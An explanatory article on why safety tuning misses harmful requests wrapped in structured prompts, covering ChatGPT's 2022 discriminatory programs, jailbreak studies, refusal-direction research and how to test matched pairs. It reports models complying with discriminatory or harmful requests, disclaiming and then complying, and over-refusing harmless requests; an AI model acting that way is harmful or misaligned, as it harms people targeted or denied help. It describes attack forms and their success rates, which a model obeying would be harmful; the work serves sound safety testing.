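# Harmful requests inside structured prompts: why safety tuning misses them, and how to test and repair it

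## Safety tuning and the ChatGPT case of December 2022

Safety tuning is the part of a chatbot's training that teaches it to decline harmful requests or handle them safely. It works better on direct requests, which ask the harmful question plainly and alone, than on structured requests, which set the same question among other instructions or tie it to a required form of reply. For example, a chatbot that declines to rank people by race in conversation may write a computer program that ranks them. The weakness affects dangerous information as well as discriminatory output. It drew wide attention within a week of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

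### How developers build a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, as Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models*, the model predicts tokens throughout a huge collection of text, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text. Much of the training text comes from the web, so it carries its writers' prejudices.

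The model writes a reply in the same way. For each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The model then takes in the prompt and everything written so far before it computes the next. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

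Each word the model produces depends on the words before it, including its own. A reply that opens with an apology will most likely continue as a refusal, and one that opens with the first line of a program will most likely continue as code. Chatbots usually pick at random from the more likely next words, so the same prompt can get a different reply each time.

A base model needs further training to be useful as an assistant. In instruction training, developers give it instructions paired with example answers and adjust its weights until it produces similar answers. They then use preference training, which relies on sets of replies in which someone has marked one as better than another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several replies to a prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the chatbot's model learns to write replies that the second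 model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a scoring model. It makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model moves from a fixed reference version.

All this takes far less computation than pretraining. For the largest models in InstructGPT, an OpenAI series that preceded ChatGPT, Türkoğlu gives 4.9 units of computation for training on example answers and 60 for the reinforcement learning. Pretraining GPT-3, the model they were built on, took 3,640 of the same units.

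Safety tuning applies the same methods to harmful requests. It teaches the model to respond with a refusal, a reply in which it declines the request, usually gives a reason, and sometimes offers a safer alternative. The model generates a refusal token by token, like any other reply.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) mixed 16,000 harmless prompts with 4,000 from a safety collection in its training data, so that the model would learn to refuse harmful requests while remaining useful for everything else. One variant added written reasoning before each safety decision. For preference training, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) marked a refusal as the better reply and the model's own earlier answer as the worse one. It tried both refusals written by people and refusals the model wrote under a special instruction, and kept the model's.

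AI models now also supply many of the preferences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 preference pairs for the open model OLMo 3. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote every preferred reply, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one. This method assumes that the larger model writes better.

The combined training has a large effect on how models respond to direct requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared base models with their finished versions. On one set of harmful prompts, where a lower score is safer, Llama 3.1 went from 19.8 to 0.8 and the Swiss model Apertus from 12.2 to 0.7. The training also increases over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, but by very different amounts. On a test of over-refusal,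 Llama 3.1 rose from 2.1 to 4.6, while Apertus rose from 2.1 to 82.6.

### The December 2022 posts

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the InstructGPT methods. Trainers wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies (OpenAI, 2022).

The InstructGPT results had already given some reason for caution. According to Türkoğlu, InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked it to be respectful. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of gender and social bias. In its launch post, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior". It added that answers could change when a user slightly rephrased a prompt or tried the same one again.

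On 4 December, Steven Piantadosi, who heads the computation and language lab at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a thread of ChatGPT's replies on Twitter. He had asked it for short Python programs. When he requested a function to judge whether someone would be a good scientist based on a description of their race and gender, ChatGPT wrote one that favored white men. He also asked for a program to decide whether to torture a person based on their country of origin, and ChatGPT wrote one with a list of countries. According to The Daily Beast's *OpenAI's Impressive New Chatbot Isn't Immune to Racism* (2022), the thread also included a reply that a child's life should not be saved if the child was an African American male. In a post that the New Statesman reproduced, Piantadosi wrote that the filters appeared to be "bypassed with simple tricks, and superficially masked".

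By contrast, ChatGPT did not comply with plain requests for racist material in three reported cases. The Daily Beast found that when a user asked for a racist joke, ChatGPT answered that it was "not capable of generating offensive or harmful content". Vock (2022), in *ChatGPT proves that AI still has a racism problem*, got the same sentence after asking for a racist story. Nonzero's *ChatGPT's Epic Shortcoming* reports that ChatGPT gave no straight answer when asked directly which national groups should be tortured.

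*ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none* (2023) asked ChatGPT a prose version of the scientist question: whether an Asian woman or a white man was more likely to be a scientist in the United States. ChatGPT declined to compare the two on race and gender alone, pointed to education, skills and experience, and then described the barriers that women of color face.

These contrasts are suggestive, but they don't come from a controlled experiment. A racist joke is a different request from a program about scientists, and the prose question about scientists appeared in a February 2023 paper, after OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's behavior. The torture example comes closest to a matched pair, in which the same model receives a direct and a structured version of one request. Asking for code did not always work. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023) reports that ChatGPT refused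 to write Python code to send a phishing email. Safety tuning may catch a request that names a crime more easily than one that leaves the model to supply the prejudice.

Piantadosi still emphasized the form of the request, telling The Daily Beast that ChatGPT "was happy to write horrible stuff" when the request came as a table or a program, though not in exactly the same way every time.

A reporter at The Intercept found the same inconsistency when asking ChatGPT for programs to identify air travelers who present a security risk. ChatGPT sometimes refused on the grounds that such a program would be discriminatory, but wrote the code after repeated requests. One version raised a traveler's risk score if the traveler was Syrian, Iraqi, Afghan or North Korean, or had visited one of those countries. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe on a given request.

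#### What the programs said

Press accounts differ on whom the scientist function counted as good scientists. Alba (2022), in *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails*, reported for Bloomberg that, according to the code, only "White or Asian men" would make good scientists. The Daily Beast, Vock, The Story Exchange and the newsletter article *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* all report that it selected only white men. Borji, whose archive reproduces the exchange as an image, writes that the answer favored white males.

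The "white men only" version is much better supported. The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than five separate checks would be, because several of these accounts describe the same thread. Alba may have seen the output of a different attempt or merged two of the replies.

Accounts of the torture program also differ. The Intercept names North Korea, Syria and Iran, but the program itself, which Nonzero prints, also includes Sudan. Nonzero found the example in The Intercept's article, so The Intercept probably shortened the list.

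#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw the thread and advised Piantadosi to give such replies a "thumbs down", the button users press to report bad answers. "What's required is a serious look at the architecture, training data and goals," Piantadosi told Alba, objecting that the company was leaving the repair to its users. OpenAI did not reply to The Daily Beast, which complained that the company had not said what its safeguards were. This complaint is only partly fair, because the launch post named two safeguards, the training on human rankings and a separate moderation tool that warns about or blocks some kinds of unsafe content. The post did not explain how either one dealt with requests for code.

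ChatGPT's answer to the scientist request had changed by the time Alba wrote, days after the launch. It now replied that "it is not appropriate to use a person's race or gender" to decide whether someone would be a good scientist. Borji gave the original prompt to the version of 30 January 2023 and got a similar but fuller answer, which listed education, creativity and hard work as the things that matter. Neither account establishes whether OpenAI had retrained the model, added a filter or done both. In February, Bass (2023) reported in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone* that the company had publicly promised to fix the technology's "glaring and subtle biases".

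The new refusal covered little beyond the request that had caused the embarrassment. *Adding guardrails to advanced chatbots* (2023) describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT for code to tell good programmers from bad ones by a demographic trait. ChatGPT objected when the trait was race or gender, but when the trait was age, it wrote a program that counted people between 25 and 40 as good programmers. It also complied when the request combined gender with age, although it had objected to gender alone. That program counted men over 30 and women over 25 as good programmers.

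*Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for a program that judges whether someone is a doctor. ChatGPT refused the version about race and gender, but answered when the request was slightly reworded or translated into another language. The reply to the translated request began with a statement that race and gender should play no part in choosing doctors, but only the white man qualified among the sample applicants included with the code. Testers therefore have to read the program, because a reply that begins with a disclaimer can still fulfill the harmful request.

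### Three forms of structured request

Piantadosi's programs belong to a wider family of prompts, and researchers have since tested three forms. A harmless request, such as how to remove limescale from a kettle, can stand in for the harmful one. Asked directly, it is one question with no conditions on the answer.

Mandated text means words that the prompt requires the model to include in its reply or leave out. For example, the user could ask the kettle question and add that the answer must contain the phrase "hard water" and must not contain the word "vinegar". The user still wants the same information, but the prompt now fixes part of the wording.

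A multi-command prompt contains several separate tasks. For example, a user might ask the model to translate a sentence about the weather into French, explain how to descale a kettle, and list five rivers in Spain. The model can complete the other two tasks whether or not it answers the kettle request.

In the remaining form, the user asks for the reply as code. A function that prints the steps for descaling a kettle only puts the ordinary answer in a program. But if the function has to take a kettle's age and the local water hardness and return whether the kettle needs descaling, the model must make up a rule for deciding. The scientist and torture programs required such rules. Piantadosi's prompts named the traits to judge by but didn't specify how to judge them, and ChatGPT wrote rules that discriminated.

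## Why direct questions are better guarded

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two reasons why safety tuning can miss a structured request. The first, competing objectives, is that the model's training to follow instructions and continue text fluently conflicts with its training to refuse. The second, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining gives the model skills that its safety tuning doesn't cover.

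Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse questions about removing limescale, and trains it on plain questions such as "How do I descale a kettle?", each paired with a refusal. The model will then refuse when a user asks directly.

### Competing objectives

Three kinds of training shape a chatbot's reply. Pretraining favors likely continuations of the text so far, instruction training favors replies that do what the prompt asks, and safety tuning favors refusing harmful requests. If a model has learned to refuse to explain how to descale a kettle, and a user asks it directly, refusing conflicts little with the other two kinds of training. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is fluent English, and it disobeys only the instruction the model has learned to refuse.

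Now suppose the user wants the answer as a numbered list of five steps, each beginning with a verb. A refusal would also break these format instructions, which are harmless in themselves. Instruction training has taught the model to follow such instructions, so they make it more likely to start a list and less likely to apologize. If the reply begins with "1.", pretraining makes a step more likely to come next than an apology.

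Part of the conflict lies in what developers train the model to maximize. For InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, it was a sum of roughly this form:

predicted human rating − β × distance from the starting model + γ × fit to pretraining text

β and γ set the weights of the last two terms. The distance term penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier behavior, and the last term rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. Both terms keep the model fluent while it learns to refuse. Wei and colleagues argue that these terms also make a trade-off between safety and pretraining unavoidable. DPO limits how far the model moves from its reference version, which has the same effect as the distance term.

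### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety tuning does. The model in the kettle example was pretrained on programs, exam papers, data files and many languages, but its safety examples were all plain English questions. If a user asks for a function that takes a kettle's age and the water hardness and returns whether to descale, the model can write it. Nothing in its safety tuning resembled a request for a program about limescale, so it may be unlikely to refuse. This can happen even if the prompt contains no instruction that conflicts with refusing.

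The two explanations imply different repairs. A developer can close a gap in coverage by adding safety examples in the missing form, but there will always be other forms to cover. Resolving competing objectives may require changing what the training rewards, and Wei and colleagues suggest bringing human values into pretraining.

Many structured requests fit both explanations. Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for Python functions, and a refusal would not have provided them. Programs may also have been rare among ChatGPT's safety training examples. Outsiders could not inspect those examples, so they could not tell how much each factor contributed.

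### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested their explanations by using them to design prompts. They compared 30 ways of presenting a harmful request, including a control that left it unchanged. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. In the main tests, the software always picked the most probable next token, which kept random variation low.

The main test used 32 harmful requests. Half were examples OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4, and the rest came from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful replies from a model. The developers therefore already knew about requests like these and had trained against them. The researchers read every reply and labeled it a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They counted any on-topic answer as a failure and did not score its accuracy, so their harmful-answer rates measure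 how often refusal failed but give little indication of how useful the answers would have been to a criminal.

Both models did very well on direct requests. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 3% of them, which is one request out of 32, and Claude v1.3 to none. Changing the form raised the rates, and combining several changes raised them much further:

| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
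| Direct request | 3% | 0% |
| Three altered forms, each used alone | 22–34% | 0–38% |
| The same three combined | 56% | 66% |
| Combined, plus a demand about style | 69% | 84% |
| Combined, plus further demands about content and format | 94% | 81% |

The three altered forms were two kinds of required text and an encoding that replaced the request's letters with other characters. Other forms also worked on GPT-4 when used alone. Surrounding the request with unrelated tasks worked 44% of the time, and demanding a data format worked 34% to 53% of the time, depending on the version.

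For GPT-4, the first combination did about as well as its parts would suggest. If the three forms worked independently, at least one would succeed on 1 − (0.78 × 0.75 × 0.66) = 61% of the requests, and the combined prompt succeeded on 56%. For Claude v1.3, the same calculation gives 48%, but the combined prompt succeeded on 66%. The forms may have reinforced one another on Claude, though with 32 requests the difference is only about six replies.

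The strongest combinations also worked on new requests. GPT-4 wrote a second set of harmful requests, and the researchers kept 317 that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when asked directly. They did not look at this set until they had finished collecting data. The two best combinations got harmful answers to 93% and 86% of these requests from GPT-4, and to 87% and 89% from Claude v1.3.

Replacing the required words with neutral ones, or reversing the rules about which words to avoid, removed most or all of the effect on GPT-4. This supports the competing-objectives explanation, because extra instructions did little unless they worked against a refusal. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play, refused every harmful request in a role-play prompt. It also refused a harmless request in the same prompts, but remained vulnerable to other forms of prompt. Its training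 seems to have taught it to refuse role-play prompts of this kind, whatever they asked for.

These results are for models from early 2023, which their developers have since replaced. The percentages don't measure how current models behave, but the comparison between direct and altered requests is still useful because it used the same requests throughout.

### How refusals follow wording

If a model learns to refuse particular kinds of prompt, small changes in wording should switch refusals on and off even when the aim of the request stays much the same. Several 2023 studies found this effect in ChatGPT.

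*Adding guardrails to advanced chatbots*, which also tested programs for judging programmers, reports that ChatGPT refused to write job interview questions for a programmer "based on race and gender", saying this would be unethical and potentially discriminatory. It offered neutral questions instead. But when the prompt asked for questions for "a black female programmer", ChatGPT wrote five, including one about the challenges the candidate had faced as a Black woman in the field.

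The second request could be innocent, since an interviewer might be preparing to meet a particular candidate. The disability results are harder to excuse, because ChatGPT answered a request for questions "based on disability" after refusing requests with the same wording for race and gender. Its questions covered the candidate's accommodations, and those for "a disabled programmer" also covered medical appointments, which US employers may not lawfully ask about. These are single replies from the March 2023 version, so they show that the inconsistency existed but not how common it was.

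In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) used six phrasings to ask ChatGPT to describe imagined people of a given race and gender. The share of replies containing the words "language model", which usually signaled a refusal, was 0% for two phrasings, 67% and 77% for two others, and 100% for the remaining two. Searching for a phrase is a crude way to count refusals, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large. The refusals also did not reliably prevent harm, since ChatGPT's descriptions under the two phrasings it always accepted contained more stereotypes than descriptions written by people.

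Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tried to predict ChatGPT's refusals from the prompt alone. They found that changing one word could determine whether ChatGPT refused. It refused to tell a joke about women but told one about men. They trained a classifier on 10,000 questions from Quora, and its predictions were correct in 76% of test cases. Plural names of groups, such as "muslims" and "girls", were among the strongest predictors of refusal, while "what are" predicted an answer.

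The classifier's 76% accuracy is only about 7 points higher than it would have scored by always guessing that ChatGPT would answer. ChatGPT answered 93% of the roughly 400 sincere questions in the test set and 53% of the roughly 600 provocative ones, so that guess would have been right about 69% of the time. Wording helped the classifier predict some refusals, but not most of them.

Reuter and Schulze also had trouble deciding what counted as a refusal. After reading more than 2,000 replies, they described a continuum and sorted the replies into eight types. In 21 cases ChatGPT disclaimed an answer and then gave it anyway, and they counted these as refusals. A tester worried about harmful content would have to count them as compliance.

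#### Questions and instructions

The researchers in these studies could not inspect or change ChatGPT's training. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested mismatched generalization more directly by training open models on 20,000 general instructions and up to 2,000 safety examples. For some models, the safety examples were harmful questions, such as how to break into a house. For others, they were the same requests phrased as instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into a house. A third group received half of each. Most of the example replies were refusals.

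Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions obeyed harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions or as a mixture of both. The examples had the same content, so the difference came from their grammatical form. If changing a question to a command weakens safety tuning, a larger change, such as asking for a program, could plausibly weaken it more, though the study did not test that.

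Bianchi and colleagues also compared asking a model for its opinion with telling it to argue for a view. For example, the models tended to disagree when asked whether they thought migrants were to blame for violence against women, but would write a reason for the claim when told to. Even the model with no added safety examples answered the opinion questions safely, so safety tuning can't explain the whole advantage of direct questions. Some of it probably comes from ordinary text, in which "Do you think…?" is often followed by disagreement and "Write a reason why…" by a reason.

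The study has two weaknesses. The researchers made most of the opinion questions by putting "Do you think that" in front of a statement, so the wording varied little. Another model scored how harmful the replies were, although the researchers also checked some by hand. The study also found that when the researchers added 2,000 safety examples without enough variety, the model refused more than half of a set of harmless questions that resembled harmful ones.

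### The refusal direction

Researchers who have a model's weights can look inside the model for the cause of a refusal. A model represents each token in a prompt as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for a pattern in these numbers that controls refusal, using 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

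They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted:

r = average activations for harmful instructions − average activations for harmless instructions

The result, r, is a list of numbers that gives the direction from "harmless" to "harmful" in the space of possible activations. The researchers calculated one list for each layer at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They then tested the lists on a separate set of instructions and chose the one that controlled refusal best as the refusal direction.

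Two experiments tested whether the direction r causes refusals. When the researchers removed the part of the activations along r, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to answer them. When they added r to the activations for 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse. For example, one refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

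#### Measuring a matched pair

Researchers can use the direction to compare two versions of a request before the model generates any text. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the activations point the same way as r and 0 when they are perpendicular to it.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, put 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They asked each question once in open-ended form and once in multiple-choice form with an order to reply with a single letter. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even when they refused the open-ended version most of the time. They also chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on questions they never refused.

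For questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the similarity to the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12. For the multiple-choice versions it was 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 measured for harmless prompts. The instruction to answer with only a letter accounted for most of the difference. When Llama received the question and options without that instruction, its reply had about a 50% probability of opening like a refusal. Adding the instruction reduced that probability to about 5%.

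The researchers then looked for the parts of Llama that favored answer letters. They switched off the ten attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) that pushed most strongly toward a letter. The probability of opening with a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect. This is evidence for competing objectives inside the model, since weakening the push toward a letter restored some of the refusal. Most of it did not return, so these heads explain only part of the effect.

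The results were much weaker for Qwen, and switching off its heads did not restore refusals. Choosing a letter is also less harmful than writing out a dangerous procedure. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge measure what a model knows, and that testers also need open questions to learn whether it would refuse.

#### What the direction cannot show

A model may register harm even when the reading along its refusal direction is weak. Arditi and colleagues say that the meaning of their direction is unclear and that it might represent something like "danger". As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal in different directions, at different positions in the prompt. A prompt can suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal in place. *HARC* (2026) found a separate harm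 signal while a model was writing its reply to a prompt that had already got past refusal. In such cases the model has the information it needs to refuse but does not use it.

Describing refusal as a single direction is also too simple. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of activation space, with up to five independent dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that many differed substantially, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. However, pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. This helps explain why a single direction worked so well in the 2024 experiments.

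More important for structured requests, a direction measured on one form of text may not control refusals in another. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) studied requests written with altered spelling or in a different script. On a small Llama model, removing the refusal direction found with ordinary English reversed 22% to 30% of refusals in English, but at most 2% when digits and symbols replaced some letters. The change in form alone does not explain this, because removing a direction found with Arabic text reversed 51% of the English refusals. But on some Gemma models, the Arabic direction controlled refusals of Arabic written in Latin letters.

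Someone testing a model can therefore use the refusal direction to compare matched pairs, provided they first check that it controls refusals in both forms. This requires the model's weights, so people outside the company can't test most commercial chatbots this way. Testers still have to read the replies, because the direction does not measure whether an answer is harmful.

### Whether larger models solve the problem

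Wei and colleagues argued that making a model larger would not by itself protect it from harmful requests. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, which does not change with size, and a more capable model has more skills, such as understanding more kinds of prompt, that safety tuning must cover. When they tested the encoded requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read them, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could read them, and gave harmful answers to 34%. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

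Their data also include counterevidence. With three popular role-play prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to between 78% and 97% of requests, while GPT-4 did so for only 50% to 75%. The newer model was safer against familiar tricks, though more vulnerable to ones that required greater skill. GPT-4 had also received more safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of model size.

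Broader comparisons have found little benefit from size alone. *HarmBench* (2024) tested six model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, against four methods of attack. Within a family, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Robustness differed substantially between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter far more than size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) likewise found no consistent advantage for larger models without explicit safety training. When researchers trained models against attacks, larger ones learned from fewer examples, though each example required more computation. Safety tuning may therefore work better on larger models, but they still need it.

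The most relevant evidence in favor of size comes from *Code Red!* (2025), which gave models harmful programming requests and found that larger models gave somewhat fewer harmful answers. Size had a correlation of −0.27 with harmful answers and 0.21 with refusals. Both correlations are weak. Size accounted for about 7% of the variation in harmful answers (0.27² ≈ 0.07).

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition to attack AI agents, models that act through software tools. More capable models were slightly less vulnerable overall, but this did not hold consistently across models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the study describes as ten times larger than GPT-4o, was not proportionally harder to attack.

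#### More time to reason

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they reply, which could help them notice the real purpose of a structured request. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview. Forty people tried to get harmful content from the model at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. The model was clearly easiest to break at the lowest level.

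*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but found that it reversed when attackers could see the reasoning, because longer reasoning gave harmful material more places to appear. In the agent competition, turning on reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. Extra reasoning helps in some settings, but a tester can't assume it works for a particular model and form of request.

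#### How far safety tuning spreads

Recent studies have examined whether safety tuning protects against prompts unlike its examples. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models' scores across many categories of safety test and found them especially uneven for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety tuning. The gap in scores was 47 points within the jailbreak tests, compared with 13.6 points within tests of general performance on unfamiliar inputs. The study likens this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. But the uneven scores could have other causes, such as some jailbreaks being stronger than others.

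*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) provides a better test, because it changed the safety examples and kept the training run the same. It measured how vulnerable each model was to each of 3,212 prompts and how closely two models' vulnerabilities matched. About 2,000 of the prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection whose training portion was among the safety examples the researchers removed. The other 1,212 were jailbreaks written by people.

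On the WildJailbreak prompts, models trained with the same safety examples had very similar weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation fell to 0.39 when the safety examples differed, even though the models came from the same run. On the jailbreaks written by people, there was no such drop. The correlation was 0.77 for models with the same safety examples and 0.82 for models with different ones. The researchers split the prompts by source only after seeing the data, so the result needs repeating. It is still what one would expect from mismatched generalization, because the safety examples mainly affected prompts that resembled them. A developer who adds safety examples in one form therefore still has to test other forms.

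## Testing the same request in direct and structured form

To measure the weakness, a tester gives one model the same harmful requests in direct and structured form and compares the rates of harmful answers, which most papers call attack success rates. If the model gives harmful answers to 2% of the direct requests and 25% of the structured ones, the gap is 23 percentage points. Most of the work is making the two halves of the test comparable and deciding which replies are harmful.

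### Choosing requests the model refuses

The test needs requests that the model refuses when asked directly, because a request it already answers can't show whether a new form weakens refusal. Three public collections are good places to start. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) has 313 requests, including at least 50 about hate, harassment and discrimination. It includes only requests that leading models refused and that have checkable answers, so a grader can tell real instructions from nonsense. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) covers 44 kinds of harm with ten requests each, and adds 20 rewordings of every request.

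Some older collections contain repetitive requests. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set, are for bomb-making instructions. A model that refuses one of these will probably refuse the rest, so a tester learns little more from 24 refusals than from one.

Even a good collection of requests needs screening against the model under test. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 30% of the plain SORRY-Bench requests, and one Mistral model to 67%. By contrast, *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 0% to 2% for six newer models on the plain requests in JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT.

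After screening, the tester should run the direct requests again and use only the second run in the comparison. Otherwise the direct rate is zero by construction, and the gap looks larger than it is. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how easily a request can pass one screening. In their main test, they sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2, and a language model that graded the replies found no harmful answers. When they sent each request 100 times, the same grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

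### Writing matched pairs

The two versions in a pair should differ only in form. If the direct version is "How do I remove limescale from a kettle?", the structured version should contain that same question alongside the other tasks or format instructions. If the structured version instead asked "What do people generally think about limescale?", the request would be milder, and the model might answer it for that reason alone.

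In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) come close to this design. They wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms: the plain original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They gave all five models the same prewritten prompts and used another model to check whether each new version preserved the original request. About 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions passed, but only 82% of the indirect questions did. Without this check, a tester could conclude that a model is safer when the rewording had only softened the request.

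Their results also show why a tester should count changes in both directions. When they translated the requests into Chinese, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to 24 requests it had handled safely in English, and safely handled 2 that it had answered harmfully in English. This was the only clear increase in harmful answers among 20 comparisons, and five others showed clear decreases. Yet for every model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the plain form and a harmful one in at least one other form. An average for each form can hide these changes, so the tester should keep the result for every pair.

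### Adding harmless requests in the same forms

Harmless requests help distinguish a model that refuses a structured request from one that can't handle the format. When Xie and colleagues encoded the SORRY-Bench requests in ciphers, GPT-3.5's harmful-answer rate fell from 16% to 2% or less. Most of the models they tested couldn't read the encoded requests and often wrote nonsense, which the benchmark counts as refusal, so the drop doesn't mean that ciphers made GPT-3.5 safer. If a model can't read a harmless encoded question, its failure to answer a harmful one doesn't show that it refused.

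Altering a request's form can also make a model's answer worse without preventing it from answering. To keep refusals from affecting the result, Souly and colleagues gave altered harmful requests to Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it to remove its safety tuning. They also gave GPT-4o ordinary multiple-choice questions in the same forms. The forms that best prevented refusals in safety-tuned models tended to make both models' answers worse.

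Testers can also use harmless requests to measure over-refusal. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, warn that training a model to refuse harmful requests in a particular form can teach it to refuse the form itself. This seems to have happened with Claude v1.3 and role play. A model that refuses every request in a given form has a harmful-answer rate of zero on that form, so only harmless requests in the same form reveal the problem.

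The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and the tester should measure it in both forms. JailbreakBench is convenient for this because it pairs each harmful request with a harmless one. For example, it pairs a request for a fake charity's business plan with a question about businesses that have illegally used donations. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna, another open model, refused 9%.

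XSTest and OR-Bench are designed to measure over-refusal. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that a well-calibrated model should answer, and OR-Bench includes OR-Bench-Hard, a set of especially difficult harmless requests. The two tests can give conflicting results for the same model. Wu and colleagues report that when they added a safety reminder to Llama 3.1's prompts, its refusals rose from 31% to 48% on OR-Bench-Hard but fell from 14% to 12% on XSTest.

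Neither test pairs each harmful request with a matching harmless one. Zhou and colleagues used XSTest as their control and found that 6% to 18% of its prompts were answered in the plain form but refused in at least one other form. They could not compare these figures closely with their results for harmful requests because the two sets cover different topics.

### Fixing the model and its settings

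Companies can change a hosted model at any time, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in December 2022, so the tester should record the exact version. The direct and structured requests should both run on that version, with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the same limit on reply length. A short limit can cut off a reply before its harmful part. The default limit in JailbreakBench is 150 tokens. Zhou and colleagues used a limit of 256 and acknowledge that they may have missed some harmful answers.

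The software must also add the markers that show a chat model where the user's message begins and ends. Xie and colleagues found that when their software left them out, the harmful-answer rates of Llama 2 and Gemma rose by 7 to 30 points. Using the markers for only the direct or only the structured prompts would create a gap that has nothing to do with the requests.

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. JailbreakBench sets it to zero, so the model always picks the most probable token. Zhou and colleagues used the same setting and sent each plain request five times to two of their models. DeepSeek-V3's wording differed in 98% of the repeats. But neither model gave a harmful response to a repeated request that it had previously answered safely, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the differences they found between forms.

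Ordinary users often get replies at a higher temperature, and they can try again. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. To estimate this risk, a tester should try each form of the request the same number of times at the temperature users get. With ten attempts at the structured version and one at the direct version, the structured version would be more likely to produce at least one harmful answer even if the form had no effect.

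### Grading the replies

Four kinds of reply need separate labels. The kettle request, standing in for a harmful one, illustrates them:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines and gives no method |
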